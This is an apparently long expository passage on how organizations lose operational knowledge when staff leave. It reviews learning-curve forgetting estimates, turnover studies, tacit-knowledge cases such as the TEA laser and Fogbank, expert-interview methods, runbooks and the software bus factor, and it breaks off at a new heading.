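Within each budget group, departments that lost senior staff failed exactly as often as those that kept them, even though losing them appears to nearly double the risk in the bottom row. A newspaper that interviewed former employees after each of the 13 failures would hear the same plausible story every time, that the departures caused the failure. Failures can also cause departures, since engineers tend to leave systems that wake them every night.

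Comparing departments with similar budgets is a sensible remedy, but it can hide harm caused by staff departures. Experienced engineers often know which maintenance is urgent and argue for it. If the upkeep stops because the person who kept asking for it has left, the neglect is one way that losing knowledge causes damage. Comparing only departments with equal upkeep would miss that part of the effect.

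The neglect view also needs a standard of proof, because almost every large system has some overdue maintenance, and an investigator who looks for neglect after an outage will find it. Under an adapted version of the attribution test, the investigator must name a specific piece of upkeep that was due before the failure, show that the organization postponed it, and explain how doing it would have prevented or shortened the outage. Pointing to years of underfunding does not meet this standard, just as pointing to the departure of the people who understood the system does not meet the original one.

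### Evidence that would separate the three explanations

The three views make different predictions, and the most informative cases are those in which only one thing changes.

| Case | If knowledge leaves with people | If routines keep it | If neglect causes failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert leaves suddenly, with budget and upkeep unchanged | Failures become more frequent or longer, especially after changes | Little happens where the work follows set procedures | Little happens once someone fills the post |
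| Upkeep falls, but nobody leaves | Staff work around most problems | Familiar work continues normally | Failures increase |
| A former expert returns during an outage | The expert recognizes the fault quickly | The expert adds little to the existing procedures | The expert helps mainly as an extra pair of hands |
| Investigators trace the fault | An undocumented dependency that the leaver knew about | A situation that no routine covered | A known defect, an overdue replacement or a missing test |

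An expert's sudden death or illness is better evidence than a layoff of whether lost knowledge causes failures, because no budget decision caused it. Layoffs are the hardest cases to interpret, since they often change staffing, upkeep and morale in the same month. This is largely why people still argue about what caused the failures of unemployment systems in 2020 and the outages at banks and airlines.

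The same failure can have more than one explanation. For example, a returning expert may recognize the fault in minutes but find that the spare part was never bought. It then makes sense to compare the possible remedies by cost and reliability. Repairing the system will often be the better choice because it also protects against the next departure.

*Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance* reports an experiment in which the chief executive of a large retail chain asked randomly chosen store managers to do what they could to keep employees from quitting. The quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and the effect returned after a reminder. Sales did not change. Because the managers were chosen at random, confounding factors such as differences in budgets are unlikely to explain these results.

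This result is modest evidence against the idea that ordinary turnover is always expensive. The managers spent more time on personnel matters and less on customer service, which may have canceled out a benefit from keeping staff. Shop work also differs greatly from systems operations, and sales figures mostly reflect skills that employees use every day. To detect losses like Ruth's, a trial would have to run for years and record what happened when somebody changed the system.

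## How fast organizations forget, and whether departures are the cause

Economists have measured forgetting mainly in factories and shops, which record their output and unit costs. If an organization loses knowledge, its unit costs should rise, so several years of records may show how fast it forgets. Published estimates range from almost all knowledge lost within a year to none lost, and two studies of the same wartime shipyards reached different results. Most of the research also doesn't separate knowledge lost when people left from knowledge that faded while they stayed.

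### The learning curve with forgetting

A learning curve relates the cost of making something to the maker's experience. In the usual form, each doubling of experience lowers the unit cost by the same percentage. The simplest version measures experience as the total number of units the organization has ever made. That total can never fall, so the curve allows productivity only to rise, as López and Suñé point out in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*.

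To make room for forgetting, researchers let old experience lose value:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of experience at the end of period *t*, and q(t) is what the organization made during that period. The retention rate, λ, is the share of earlier experience that still counts one period later. Unit cost then follows

c(t) = A × K(t)^(−b)

where *A* is the cost when K equals 1, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. With *b* at 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by about 20%.

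Differences in λ, the share of experience an organization keeps each month, compound quickly. If production stops, an organization that keeps 75% a month has about 3% of its experience left after a year (0.75¹²), while one that keeps 96% has about 61% (0.96¹²).

Forgetting also limits how much experience can accumulate. If output is steady, K levels off at q/(1 − λ), where each month's new experience just replaces what fades. For a yard that builds ten ships a month, that limit is 40 ships' worth of experience at a retention rate of 0.75 and 250 ships' worth at 0.96. If the yard then closes for three months, its stock falls to about 17 at the lower rate and 221 at the higher one. With *b* at 0.32, the next ship costs 32% more at the lower rate and 4% more at the higher one.

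Researchers cannot observe K directly, so they estimate λ by fitting the curve to records of output and cost. When costs rise after a slowdown, the best fit is a low λ, so researchers can mistake the effect of late parts, or of anything else that raises costs at the same time, for forgetting.

### Ships, pizzas and aircraft

The best-known early estimate comes from Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied them in 1990 and concluded that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, according to a passage from César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would keep 3% to 14% of its knowledge after a year.

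Argote, Beckman and Epple, whose study is the one most often cited for fast forgetting, also tested whether departures were the cause. When they added the yards' hiring and separation rates to the model, neither had a significant effect on productivity. According to Sune and Fernandez (2009), in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*, Argote and her colleagues presumed that the yards' structure had protected them from turnover. That would fit Ton and Huckman's finding that turnover did no harm in stores where managers enforced set procedures.

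Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. The stores were franchises of the same corporation and belonged to ten owners. The cost of making a pizza fell as stores gained experience, but the knowledge they gained depreciated rapidly.

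Later papers disagree about how rapidly the stores lost knowledge. Sune and Fernandez report that a store kept 47.4% of its knowledge over a month, which would leave about 0.01% after a year. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, report that it kept 5% over a year. The monthly figure is probably right, because the data were weekly and a retention rate of 83% a week gives about 47% over four weeks. By either account, experience from a year earlier did very little to lower costs. λ covers only the experience that was still lowering costs, so a low value doesn't mean that the staff had forgotten how to make a pizza. Darr and colleagues suggested high turnover as a possible cause, but according to López and Suñé their data did not support that hypothesis.

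The economist Lanier Benkard estimated a slower rate of forgetting in 2000, using Lockheed's production of large passenger jets. The company kept about 61% of its experience over a year, or 96% a month. The lower of the two rates in the arithmetic above therefore comes from the pessimistic end of the shipyard range, and the higher one comes from Benkard's aircraft estimate. Benkard, too, thought that turnover might play an important part, but it was not his main question.

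### What better records did to the estimates

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) re-estimated forgetting at the shipyards using primary sources from the National Archives, which were detailed enough to account for changes in what each yard was building. This matters because a yard that switches to a different kind of ship will have higher costs for a while even if it has forgotten nothing. Thompson's estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero."

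Second-hand accounts of Thompson's figures also conflict. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* repeats a monthly loss of 3% to 6%, which leaves between 48% and 69% after a year. David and Brachet put the share left after a year at 35%, which implies a loss of about 8% a month. Thompson's own summary is safer to rely on, and it leaves open whether the yards forgot anything.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, similarly challenged the aircraft estimate, arguing that simpler explanations fit the facts at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, so they knew what happened on the assembly line when production slowed. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they first looked at strikes at McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed,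 during which supervisors and managers took the workers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike and soon returned to normal.

They then built a cost model that included strikes, parts shortages and airliners grounded for maintenance. Grounded airliners affect production because airlines may demand replacement parts that the manufacturer has to pull from unfinished planes. The model followed the MD-80's actual costs closely, even in a period when costs rose as output grew. For Lockheed's jet, the plane Benkard studied, they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so their reanalysis of it is the weaker half of the paper. It gives good reason to doubt Benkard's rate but doesn't show what the true rate was.

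The strikes are weaker evidence about departures than they seem, because the strikers came back. Costs would have recovered quickly whether the plant's routines had kept the knowledge or the returning workers had brought it back with them.

Two studies outside this dispute found slow forgetting or none. Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from experience and 13% of the gains from deliberate projects. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no depreciation.

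| Setting | Reported retention | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships (Argote, Beckman and Epple) | 75–85% a month | 3–14% |
| Pizza stores (Darr and colleagues) | 47.4% a month or 5% a year | 0.01% or 5% |
| Aircraft (Benkard) | 61% a year | 61% |
| Liberty ships (Thompson) | 94–97% a month, 35% a year, or no loss | 48–69%, 35% or 100% |
| Ambulance companies (David and Brachet) | 70% a quarter | 24% |
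| Car-parts suppliers, quality gains only (Agrawal and Muthulingam) | about 84–87% a year | about 84–87% |
| Architectural engineering firm | nearly everything | close to 100% |

David and Brachet suggest that service companies may be worse than manufacturers at retaining what they learn. The engineering firm is an exception, though perhaps its old drawings and calculations preserved some of its knowledge. Real differences between kinds of work surely explain some of the variation in the estimates. Some also comes from which other explanations each researcher could rule out, since the estimated loss shrank in both industries that were studied again with better data.

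### Separating departures from fading skills

To find out whose experience a company is losing, researchers need to know who did each piece of work, how well it went and when each person left. Total output figures don't include these details, but David and Brachet had them for ambulance crews in Mississippi.

One study split a company's useful experience into what its current staff had learned, what newcomers were adding and what former staff had learned before leaving. Current staff keep a share λ of their past experience from one quarter to the next. The company keeps a share γ of the experience of those who have left. If γ equals λ, the company loses nothing from a departure beyond ordinary forgetting, perhaps because its procedures preserve the leaver's methods. If γ is zero, the company immediately loses everything the person knew. Earlier studies had no data on individuals, so they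 had to assume that γ equals λ, meaning that a former worker's experience is as useful as a current worker's.

David and Brachet measured performance as the time from when a crew received an alert to when it arrived at the hospital with an injured patient, which averaged 36 minutes. They used about 613,000 runs between 1991 and 2005 to reconstruct each paramedic's experience, and analyzed performance from 2001 on. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is near and free, so the veterans did not get a special selection of cases. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on the time before a crew hears about a call, which paramedics cannot influence, and found that experience made no difference to it.

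David and Brachet estimate that the company retains 77% of the benefit of a current paramedic's past experience from one quarter to the next (λ = 0.77), but only 37% of a former paramedic's (γ = 0.37). After a year, about 35% of the benefit remains for a current paramedic and 2% for a former one. They attribute 62% of the forgetting to turnover and 38% to fading skills among those who stayed.

They also show why the shipyard study could have missed an effect of departures. A company that replaces its most experienced paramedic has the same turnover rate as one that replaces a beginner. When they added hiring and separation rates to their own analysis, as Argote, Beckman and Epple had done, the rates at first seemed very harmful. That effect disappeared when they compared each area only with itself over time, probably because small rural companies had both higher turnover and longer drives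 to the hospital. Even then, the individual records showed a large loss from departures. Finding no effect of turnover rates is therefore weak evidence that departures don't matter.

This is the best direct evidence that departures cause forgetting, but the loss in performance is smaller than the percentages suggest. A paramedic with 50% more experience was only about 40 seconds faster per run. By that estimate, losing three-quarters of one's experience would add roughly two minutes to a 36-minute run. That delay can matter a great deal to a badly injured patient, but the company can still do its job. In shipbuilding, where costs fall 20% for each doubling of experience, the same loss of experience would raise costs by more than half. Interpreting a retention rate therefore requires knowing how much performance depends on experience.

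The paramedics did not leave at random either, so budget cuts could confound this result. David and Brachet caution that their results may not apply to work that people do jointly, which includes most systems operation.

### Unexpected deaths

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, 2022) avoids this confounding by using about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. After a death, the surviving colleagues' wages rose on average and they became more likely to stay, which would not be expected if employers could easily hire equally good replacements. The gains went to people in the same occupation as the person who died. When a highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, which suggests that their work had depended on that person.

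So experienced workers are hard to replace from outside, and losing one can make others less productive. But wages measure operational knowledge only indirectly. They would also rise if the employer needed someone to cover extra shifts while it looked for a replacement. The study doesn't show whether anything broke, or whether the worker who died would have known how to fix it.

### Slower work with every expert still present

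Turnover also brings in new workers, and their arrival alone can lower productivity. López and Suñé followed a production line for 225 shifts as workers cut salted codfish with mechanical saws. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed the same throughout. At first, about three permanent workers ran the line and produced over 20% more than the company's standard. When demand rose, the company put six to ten people on the line, many of them temporary workers with no experience. Efficiency fell by about a third, to roughly 80% of the standard. It recovered once nearly all the temporary workers had left.

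The group lost efficiency in episodes, each time a new temporary worker joined and lowered its average experience. This was partly because beginners are afraid of the fast-moving blade and work slowly next to it. López and Suñé estimated from these data that doubling the group's average experience raised its efficiency by about 32%.

They call this forgetting, which stretches the word, because no expert had left and the company knew as much about cutting cod as before. By their definition, the line would also "learn" if it dismissed its beginners. They measured dilution of the crew's experience by beginners, which managers should distinguish from loss because the remedies differ. Training and time fix dilution, but when knowledge is lost, there may be nobody left to teach it. The experienced crew never ran the line with ten people, so crowding or the peak-season rush may explain part of the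 drop.

An operations team that takes on several recruits at once will probably have a similar slump. It may be worse, because engineers have to stop their own work to answer a newcomer's questions, while the cod cutters worked at separate stations.

### Systems whose output nobody counts in units

The learning curve is misleading when applied directly to the payment job from the invented example. The job ran every night, so if each run counts as experience, the team's stock of experience grew steadily after Ruth left. But nobody learned from those runs what happens when the bank-details file is late. For that kind of knowledge, q(t) should count the times somebody dealt with the fault or had to reason about it, and there were perhaps four of those over several years.

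A retention rate is also an average over many small skills, most of which many people share. Ruth's knowledge was a single fact that only she knew, so the company lost it all at once when she left, and a monthly rate can't describe that kind of loss. An organization could have a retention rate of 96% a month and still lose the one fact that prevents its worst failure. The same problem arises when people leave software projects.

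People who stay forget as well. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, drew on psychological research to distinguish continuous tasks such as riding a bicycle, which people hardly forget, from procedural tasks such as operating a computer, which they forget considerably. In the ambulance data, each day since a paramedic's last trauma run added about a second to the next one, and David and Brachet found little sign that other emergencies, such as strokes, kept trauma skills fresh. If the same holds for operations, engineers must practice restoring databases to stay ready to do it, because routine maintenance will not keep that skill fresh. An employer that works only on retaining staff will not address this part of the loss.

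A stable level of service can hide the effects of a departure because somebody else does the extra work. Sune and Fernandez interviewed staff in a university management department about 33 occasions on which one lecturer had replaced another. Students got their lectures each time, but a new lecturer needed about four times the usual preparation in the first semester and at least three semesters to become expert in a subject. There was less extra work where coordinators had standardized the course and its materials, and courses that lost the coordinator took much longer to settle down. These are the staff's own estimates, but an operations manager could collect the same kind of evidence by recording how long a successor takes to make a routine change safely.

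For failures, the closest equivalent to the ambulance measure is the time from the first alarm to the restoration of service, which many organizations already record. To estimate how much departures slow recovery, they would also have to record who responded, the kind of fault, and how often each responder had dealt with that kind before. Serious outages are rare and differ from one another, so a single company would seldom have enough of them for a reliable estimate. David and Brachet used about 140,000 ambulance runs to compare the effects of turnover and fading skills.

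Repeated mistakes are another possible measure. UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes research on pharmaceutical companies, which turn from innovation back to safety after a serious error and then gradually become less careful. The researchers offer turnover as one explanation, alongside complacency after a long period without errors, reorganization, investor pressure and new executives. The same explanations could apply when an operations team has the same outage twice, but the team can at least check whether anyone who handled the first outage was still there for the second.

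In the car-parts study, suppliers lost less of the knowledge they had built into technology than of the knowledge held in routines or by employees. Their gains from quality assurance did not fade, but their gains from process changes did. A payment program that refuses to run on an old file has knowledge built into technology, the more durable kind. Ruth's later start time was a process change, and it lasted seven months without her.

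## Which operational knowledge can be written down

Ruth could have explained the 3:30 start in a sentence, and her employer lost the explanation only because nobody asked for it. Other knowledge is much harder to write down. Michael Polanyi, the physical chemist who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, said that we can know more than we can tell.

Polanyi's remark covers situations that differ greatly for an employer. The sociologist Harry Collins separated three of them in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because of circumstances, such as when someone keeps a secret, runs out of time, or doesn't realize that a colleague needs telling. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. A physicist can write down rules for balancing a bicycle, but no rider could apply them fast enough to stay upright. Collective tacit knowledge comes from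 living in a community, as when a cyclist in city traffic senses whether a driver will give way. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and compares individuals to parasites that feed on it.

Computer operations need little somatic knowledge, whereas a power-station operator may recognize a failing pump by its sound. Computer operations do need a good deal of collective knowledge, such as how seriously to take a request that the finance department calls urgent. This knowledge is nearly impossible to write down, but it survives a single resignation because the remaining staff share it and newcomers learn it from them. Relational knowledge is much easier to record, but sometimes only one person has it. In that case, much of what a company loses when that person leaves is knowledge it could have recorded.

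### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful new gas laser that was fairly cheap to build. The next year Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked there.

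In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one detail that the papers failed to convey. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, and builders who had seen a working model put up a metal frame to hold it close to the top electrode. Builders with only a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. The diagram showed the connection correctly, but not that the lead had to be short. A long lead has too much inductance, which slows changes in the current and kept the laser from firing.

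Visits often failed too, because the hosts didn't know which features mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. A British laboratory found them impossible to make. Another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

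Some of the failures were due more to secrecy than to any limit of language. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always proved it had built the laser but never gave enough detail for readers to build their own. Later articles gave more detail, and one included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that planned to follow that article still telephoned the authors first to check the measurements. By then two Canadian companies were making the laser for sale, so people could buy one without learning most of the craft.

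A later case shows that readers can miss a vital detail even when it is in the written record. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals kept vibrating far longer than anyone elsewhere could measure. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow finally matched the result in 1999, during a Russian colleague's second week-long visit. Watching him taught them to hang the crystal on a very short thread. One of the Russians' publications had a diagram with a short thread, but readers could easily take it for a simplified sketch. According to a Nature editorial, Western researchers also struggled for years with different greases for the thread before they realized that one of the Russians sometimes ran it across the bridge of his nose.

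Collins calls one such difficulty "mismatched salience": the expert doesn't realize what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The payment schedule had the same problem. It recorded the 3:30 start accurately, but Ruth's successor could not tell that the time mattered.

The Glasgow group said they learned patience most of all. Their visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he accepted a reading. Operations teams could easily record this kind of knowledge. For example, a note that a database restore normally appears stuck for forty minutes may stop the next person from canceling it after twenty.

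### Fogbank

The best-known lost production process is the one for a secret material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76 warhead that American submarines carry. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a program to extend the warhead's life and needed new Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, concluded that the NNSA no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of production in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

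NNSA recognized the danger at the start and planned three precautions. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years to relearn the process, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules that the program manager had no authority to settle. Work in the pilot plant lapsed after 2003, when NNSA moved money to other weapons, and resumed only in part. The agency also shelved the alternative material because the Navy preferred Fogbank, computer modeling was not yet good enough to prove that a substitute would work, and NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank since it had done so before. Its own review of an earlier warhead program had warned against relying on such assumptions.

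In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the alternative material, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

A 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's journal, quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*, explains what went wrong when engineers reconstructed the Fogbank process from historical records. The material they made was too pure. The old purification method had left behind an impurity that subtly changed the material's structure, and a later stage of production depended on that change. Modern cleaning removed more of the impurity. Once the engineers understood this,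 they added the impurity in a separate step and monitored the amount.

Nobody in the 1980s had documented the impurity's role, tested for the impurity or controlled it, so presumably nobody knew it mattered. The original scientists had noted similar production failures, apparently without finding this cause. This nearly fits Collins's category of "unrecognized knowledge," in which people do something a particular way without realizing that it matters, and learners copy the habit. The Fogbank workers had the right habit, but exit interviews with all of them would not have revealed why it worked.

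Keeping the plant running might have preserved the habit. If the cleaning method had then changed, the staff could have compared a bad batch with the previous week's good one. Operations teams can similarly guard against unknown dependencies, such as a program that works only because its server restarts often, by keeping a complete copy of the old working setup, running it alongside the new one for a while, and changing one thing at a time. Desmond (2016) draws the parallel in *Chasing Fogbank*, a column for software developers, and warns that even a large investment in documentation can't catch everything.

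In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or the knowledge of how to make it, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. The agency said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center argued separately that GAO had found terrible mismanagement and no lack of technical expertise.

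That second point is partly right. GAO blamed management and noted that the plant's one-year delay corresponded almost exactly to the program's. But GAO also said plainly that NNSA had lost production knowledge, and the plant's opening date was critical only because the agency had to relearn the process. Under the attribution test, the loss of general production experience is a plausible contributing cause, because people had that experience, they left, and NNSA admits that their absence made the work harder. The impurity fails the first step of the test because no one who left had known about it.

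Los Alamos National Laboratory has since invested in keeping records. A 2026 magazine from the lab describes a research center that preserves knowledge and a division that supplies information to the lab's weapons programs. These records should help when a process exists only in an old engineer's notes. If an impurity went unnoticed, a stored sample of the original material would probably be more useful than written records.

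### How to question an expert

Experts who want to pass on what they know still leave out a lot, because many steps become automatic with practice. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed the teaching and compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps that the researchers had compiled with three other surgeons.

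| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average share that the experts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts told their students how to perform an action only 13% of the time. The researchers then interviewed the same experts about the operation. On average, the experts described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with structured questions.

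Three experts are too few for precise percentages, and because the comparison used transcripts, a step that a teacher showed without speaking may have counted as missing. On the other hand, the list contained only steps that some surgeon had been able to describe, so it left out anything that all of them did without noticing. The study is most useful as a warning about handover notes. Even under skilled questioning, the experts left out a third of the known steps on average, which is a good reason to question more than one expert.

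The structured questions came from cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and decide while they work. One is the critical decision method. *Protocols for CTA*, a guide to such interviews, traces it to human factors psychology. The interviewer asks for a real incident that tested the expert's skill. The expert tells the story once, then the two go back through it and mark each point where the expert judged the situation or chose what to do. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, what they expected to happen next, and what else they considered. The last questions are hypothetical, such as what a beginner would have done there.

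An employer could have used this method with Ruth. When she was asked to list what her successor should know, she wrote notes on eleven systems but left out the 3:30 start. If an interviewer had asked her about a day when payments went badly wrong, she would very likely have described the old file, the late export and her talk with Tom. She would then almost certainly have seen what a newcomer might do to cause the same trouble again, if asked. The method still depends on the expert having lived through a suitable incident and remembering it, whether a person or an AI tool asks the questions.

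Applied cognitive task analysis is a simplified form of cognitive task analysis for people who are not psychologists. According to Commoncog's *An easier method for extracting tacit knowledge*, the interviewer first draws a diagram of the task to find its most mentally demanding parts. The interviewer then uses a "knowledge audit" to explore the expertise behind those parts, and a simulated scenario to see how the expert's assessment changes as events unfold. Finally, the interviewer combines the answers of several experts in one table.

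*Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018) describes a project in which three psychologists taught this version to 25 engineers in the petroleum additives business, who then interviewed their expert colleagues. So a company can do this work with its own staff. The paper reports that the results had high face validity, meaning they looked right to those who judged them. That is much weaker evidence than fewer mistakes by successors would be.

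### Whether runbooks are complete and used

In computer operations, the answers would usually go into a runbook, the written steps for carrying out an operation or handling a known failure. There is very little direct evidence on how complete runbooks are or how often people follow them during an outage. Judging by the surgical figures, a runbook written from memory will probably have large gaps. But an engineer, unlike a surgeon, can carry out the procedure while she writes and copy the commands from the computer's history. This should capture her actions much better than her decisions, so many runbooks probably list the right commands without explaining what normal output looks like or when it would be dangerous to continue.

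Researchers have slightly more evidence on why organizations fail to write things down. For *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force*, Lee (2024) interviewed 26 civilian employees from eight Air Force organizations, which kept losing knowledge despite official policies for retaining it. Interviewees said that other tasks took priority, managers concentrated on near-term goals, and nobody was held accountable for the loss. People improvised when processes were undocumented. Lee calls this tolerated forgetting, because the organizations neither intended the loss nor did much about it. These are the impressions of staff at one employer, and Lee, who also works for the Air Force, thanks friends and colleagues who took part. Still, their accounts match what the engineers at the space research center said about undocumented failures.

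Readers can misunderstand even a complete runbook. The programmers in Naur's production-monitoring case had the documentation but regularly got stuck because they had misunderstood it. A team can check for both gaps and misunderstandings with a rehearsal. Somebody who did not write the runbook follows it on a test system, while the author watches and speaks only to prevent damage. Each question or wrong turn shows where the text needs work. The rehearsal takes an afternoon and has to happen before the author leaves.

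### What to record, and how long it stays true

Operational knowledge varies in how well it can be written down and how soon the written record becomes wrong. The ratings below are judgments, because we lack measurements of how quickly such records become inaccurate.

| Knowledge | How far a record can hold it | Method | How fast the record goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and credentials, such as addresses, passwords and contacts | Almost completely | An inventory, a password vault, and contacts listed by role as well as by name | Quickly, often within months, but the error is usually obvious on first use |
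| Couplings | Well if somebody knows of them, and otherwise not at all | Software that traces which programs exchange data, interviews about past failures, and trial shutdowns | With any change to either part, often without a visible sign |
| Reasons for past decisions | Almost completely on the day, and poorly a few years later | A note beside the setting, written when somebody makes the decision | Slowly, though the reason may stop applying |
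| Diagnostic judgment | Partly: the clues and common mistakes, but little of the skill in weighing them | Critical decision interviews, accounts of past incidents, and joint work on real faults | Slowly while the system stays the same, and suddenly after a redesign |

An out-of-date record does the most harm when readers cannot tell that it is old. If a contact list still names Tom after he retires, the caller finds out in a minute and asks for his replacement. An old diagram of couplings, however, looks just like a current one. If it omits the supplier export, an engineer may use it to rule out the true cause of a failure. It is therefore better to generate such diagrams automatically from the running system where possible, and to date those drawn by hand.

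Reasons are the most worthwhile thing to record, because writing them down at the time takes almost no effort and they may be impossible to recover later. Ruth needed only two sentences next to the start time, one saying that the supplier file can arrive after 2:30 and the other that the job can be moved once it checks the file's date. The second sentence matters almost as much as the first because it tells a successor when the precaution is no longer necessary, which keeps the schedule from accumulating old settings that everyone is afraid to change.

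Writing is usually not the best way to pass on diagnostic judgment. An expert will probably teach a colleague more by working through a real fault together, because the colleague can ask about anything that looks strange. But an expert who is leaving soon may not see another serious fault. In that case, a critical decision interview about the worst outage they remember is a sensible use of the time.

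## Counting how many people a software system depends on

An employer that wants to interview its experts before they leave first has to know who they are. In software, researchers try to identify them from records of changes to the code. The usual measure is the bus factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. Many papers call it the truck factor.

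People worried about software depending on too few people before there was a way to measure it. In 1994, an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a false report to the Python programming language's mailing list that its creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to Python was its dependence on one man.

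### Avelino's method

Most teams keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which stores every change with its author and date. Programmers call one recorded set of changes a commit. In 2016 Avelino, Passos and colleagues, in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, used these records to estimate the bus factor automatically. Their program first discards code that came from outside the project and merges the different names under which one person appears. It then scores each developer's "degree of authorship" of each file:

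DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

- **FA** (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise.
- **DL** (deliveries) is the number of changes the developer made to the file.
- **AC** (acceptances) is the number of changes everyone else made to it.

Creating a file adds about as much to a developer's score as making seven changes to it. Other people's changes lower the score, but because of the logarithm, each one lowers it by less than the one before.

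The program divides each score by the highest score for the same file. A developer counts as an author if this ratio is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293, so a file can have several authors. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The bus factor is the number of developers it removed.

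Suppose Ruth's team had written the payment program in five files. The table shows how many changes each person made to each file, with an asterisk for the file's creator and the score in brackets.

| File | Ruth | Sam | Priya | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment run | 12* (5.91) | 3 (2.96) | none | Ruth |
| Bank-details reader | 6* (5.15) | none | 1 (2.83) | Ruth |
| Returned payments | 4* (4.42) | 6 (3.76) | none | Ruth and Sam |
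| Approval screen | none | 8* (5.35) | 2 (2.92) | Sam |
| Login page | none | none | 3* (4.88) | Priya |

For the returned-payments file, Ruth's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 4 − 0.321 × ln 7, or 4.42. Sam's score is 85% of hers, so both are authors. Ruth is an author of three files, more than anyone else, so the program removes her first. Three of the five files still have an author, so it removes Sam next. Only the login page then has an author, so the bus factor is two.

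By this measure the project could continue without Ruth, and the payment job did for seven months. But the table doesn't show why the job starts at 3:30. It also leaves out Tom, because he never changed the payment program.

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular systems on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The bus factor was one in 45 systems and two in another 42, so about two-thirds depended on one or two people. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are included. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 with its thousands of small installation recipes included and two without them.

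Avelino and colleagues then asked the developers whether they agreed, and got usable answers from 62 projects. With unclear replies excluded, developers of 84% of the projects agreed at least partly that the method had identified their main developers, but only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over. Two projects had already lost their one key developer and found a successor, while a third had become almost inactive. The researchers asked their questions on the projects' public pages, where admitting a weakness might put off users, so the 53% may be a little low.

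### Line ownership and shares of changes

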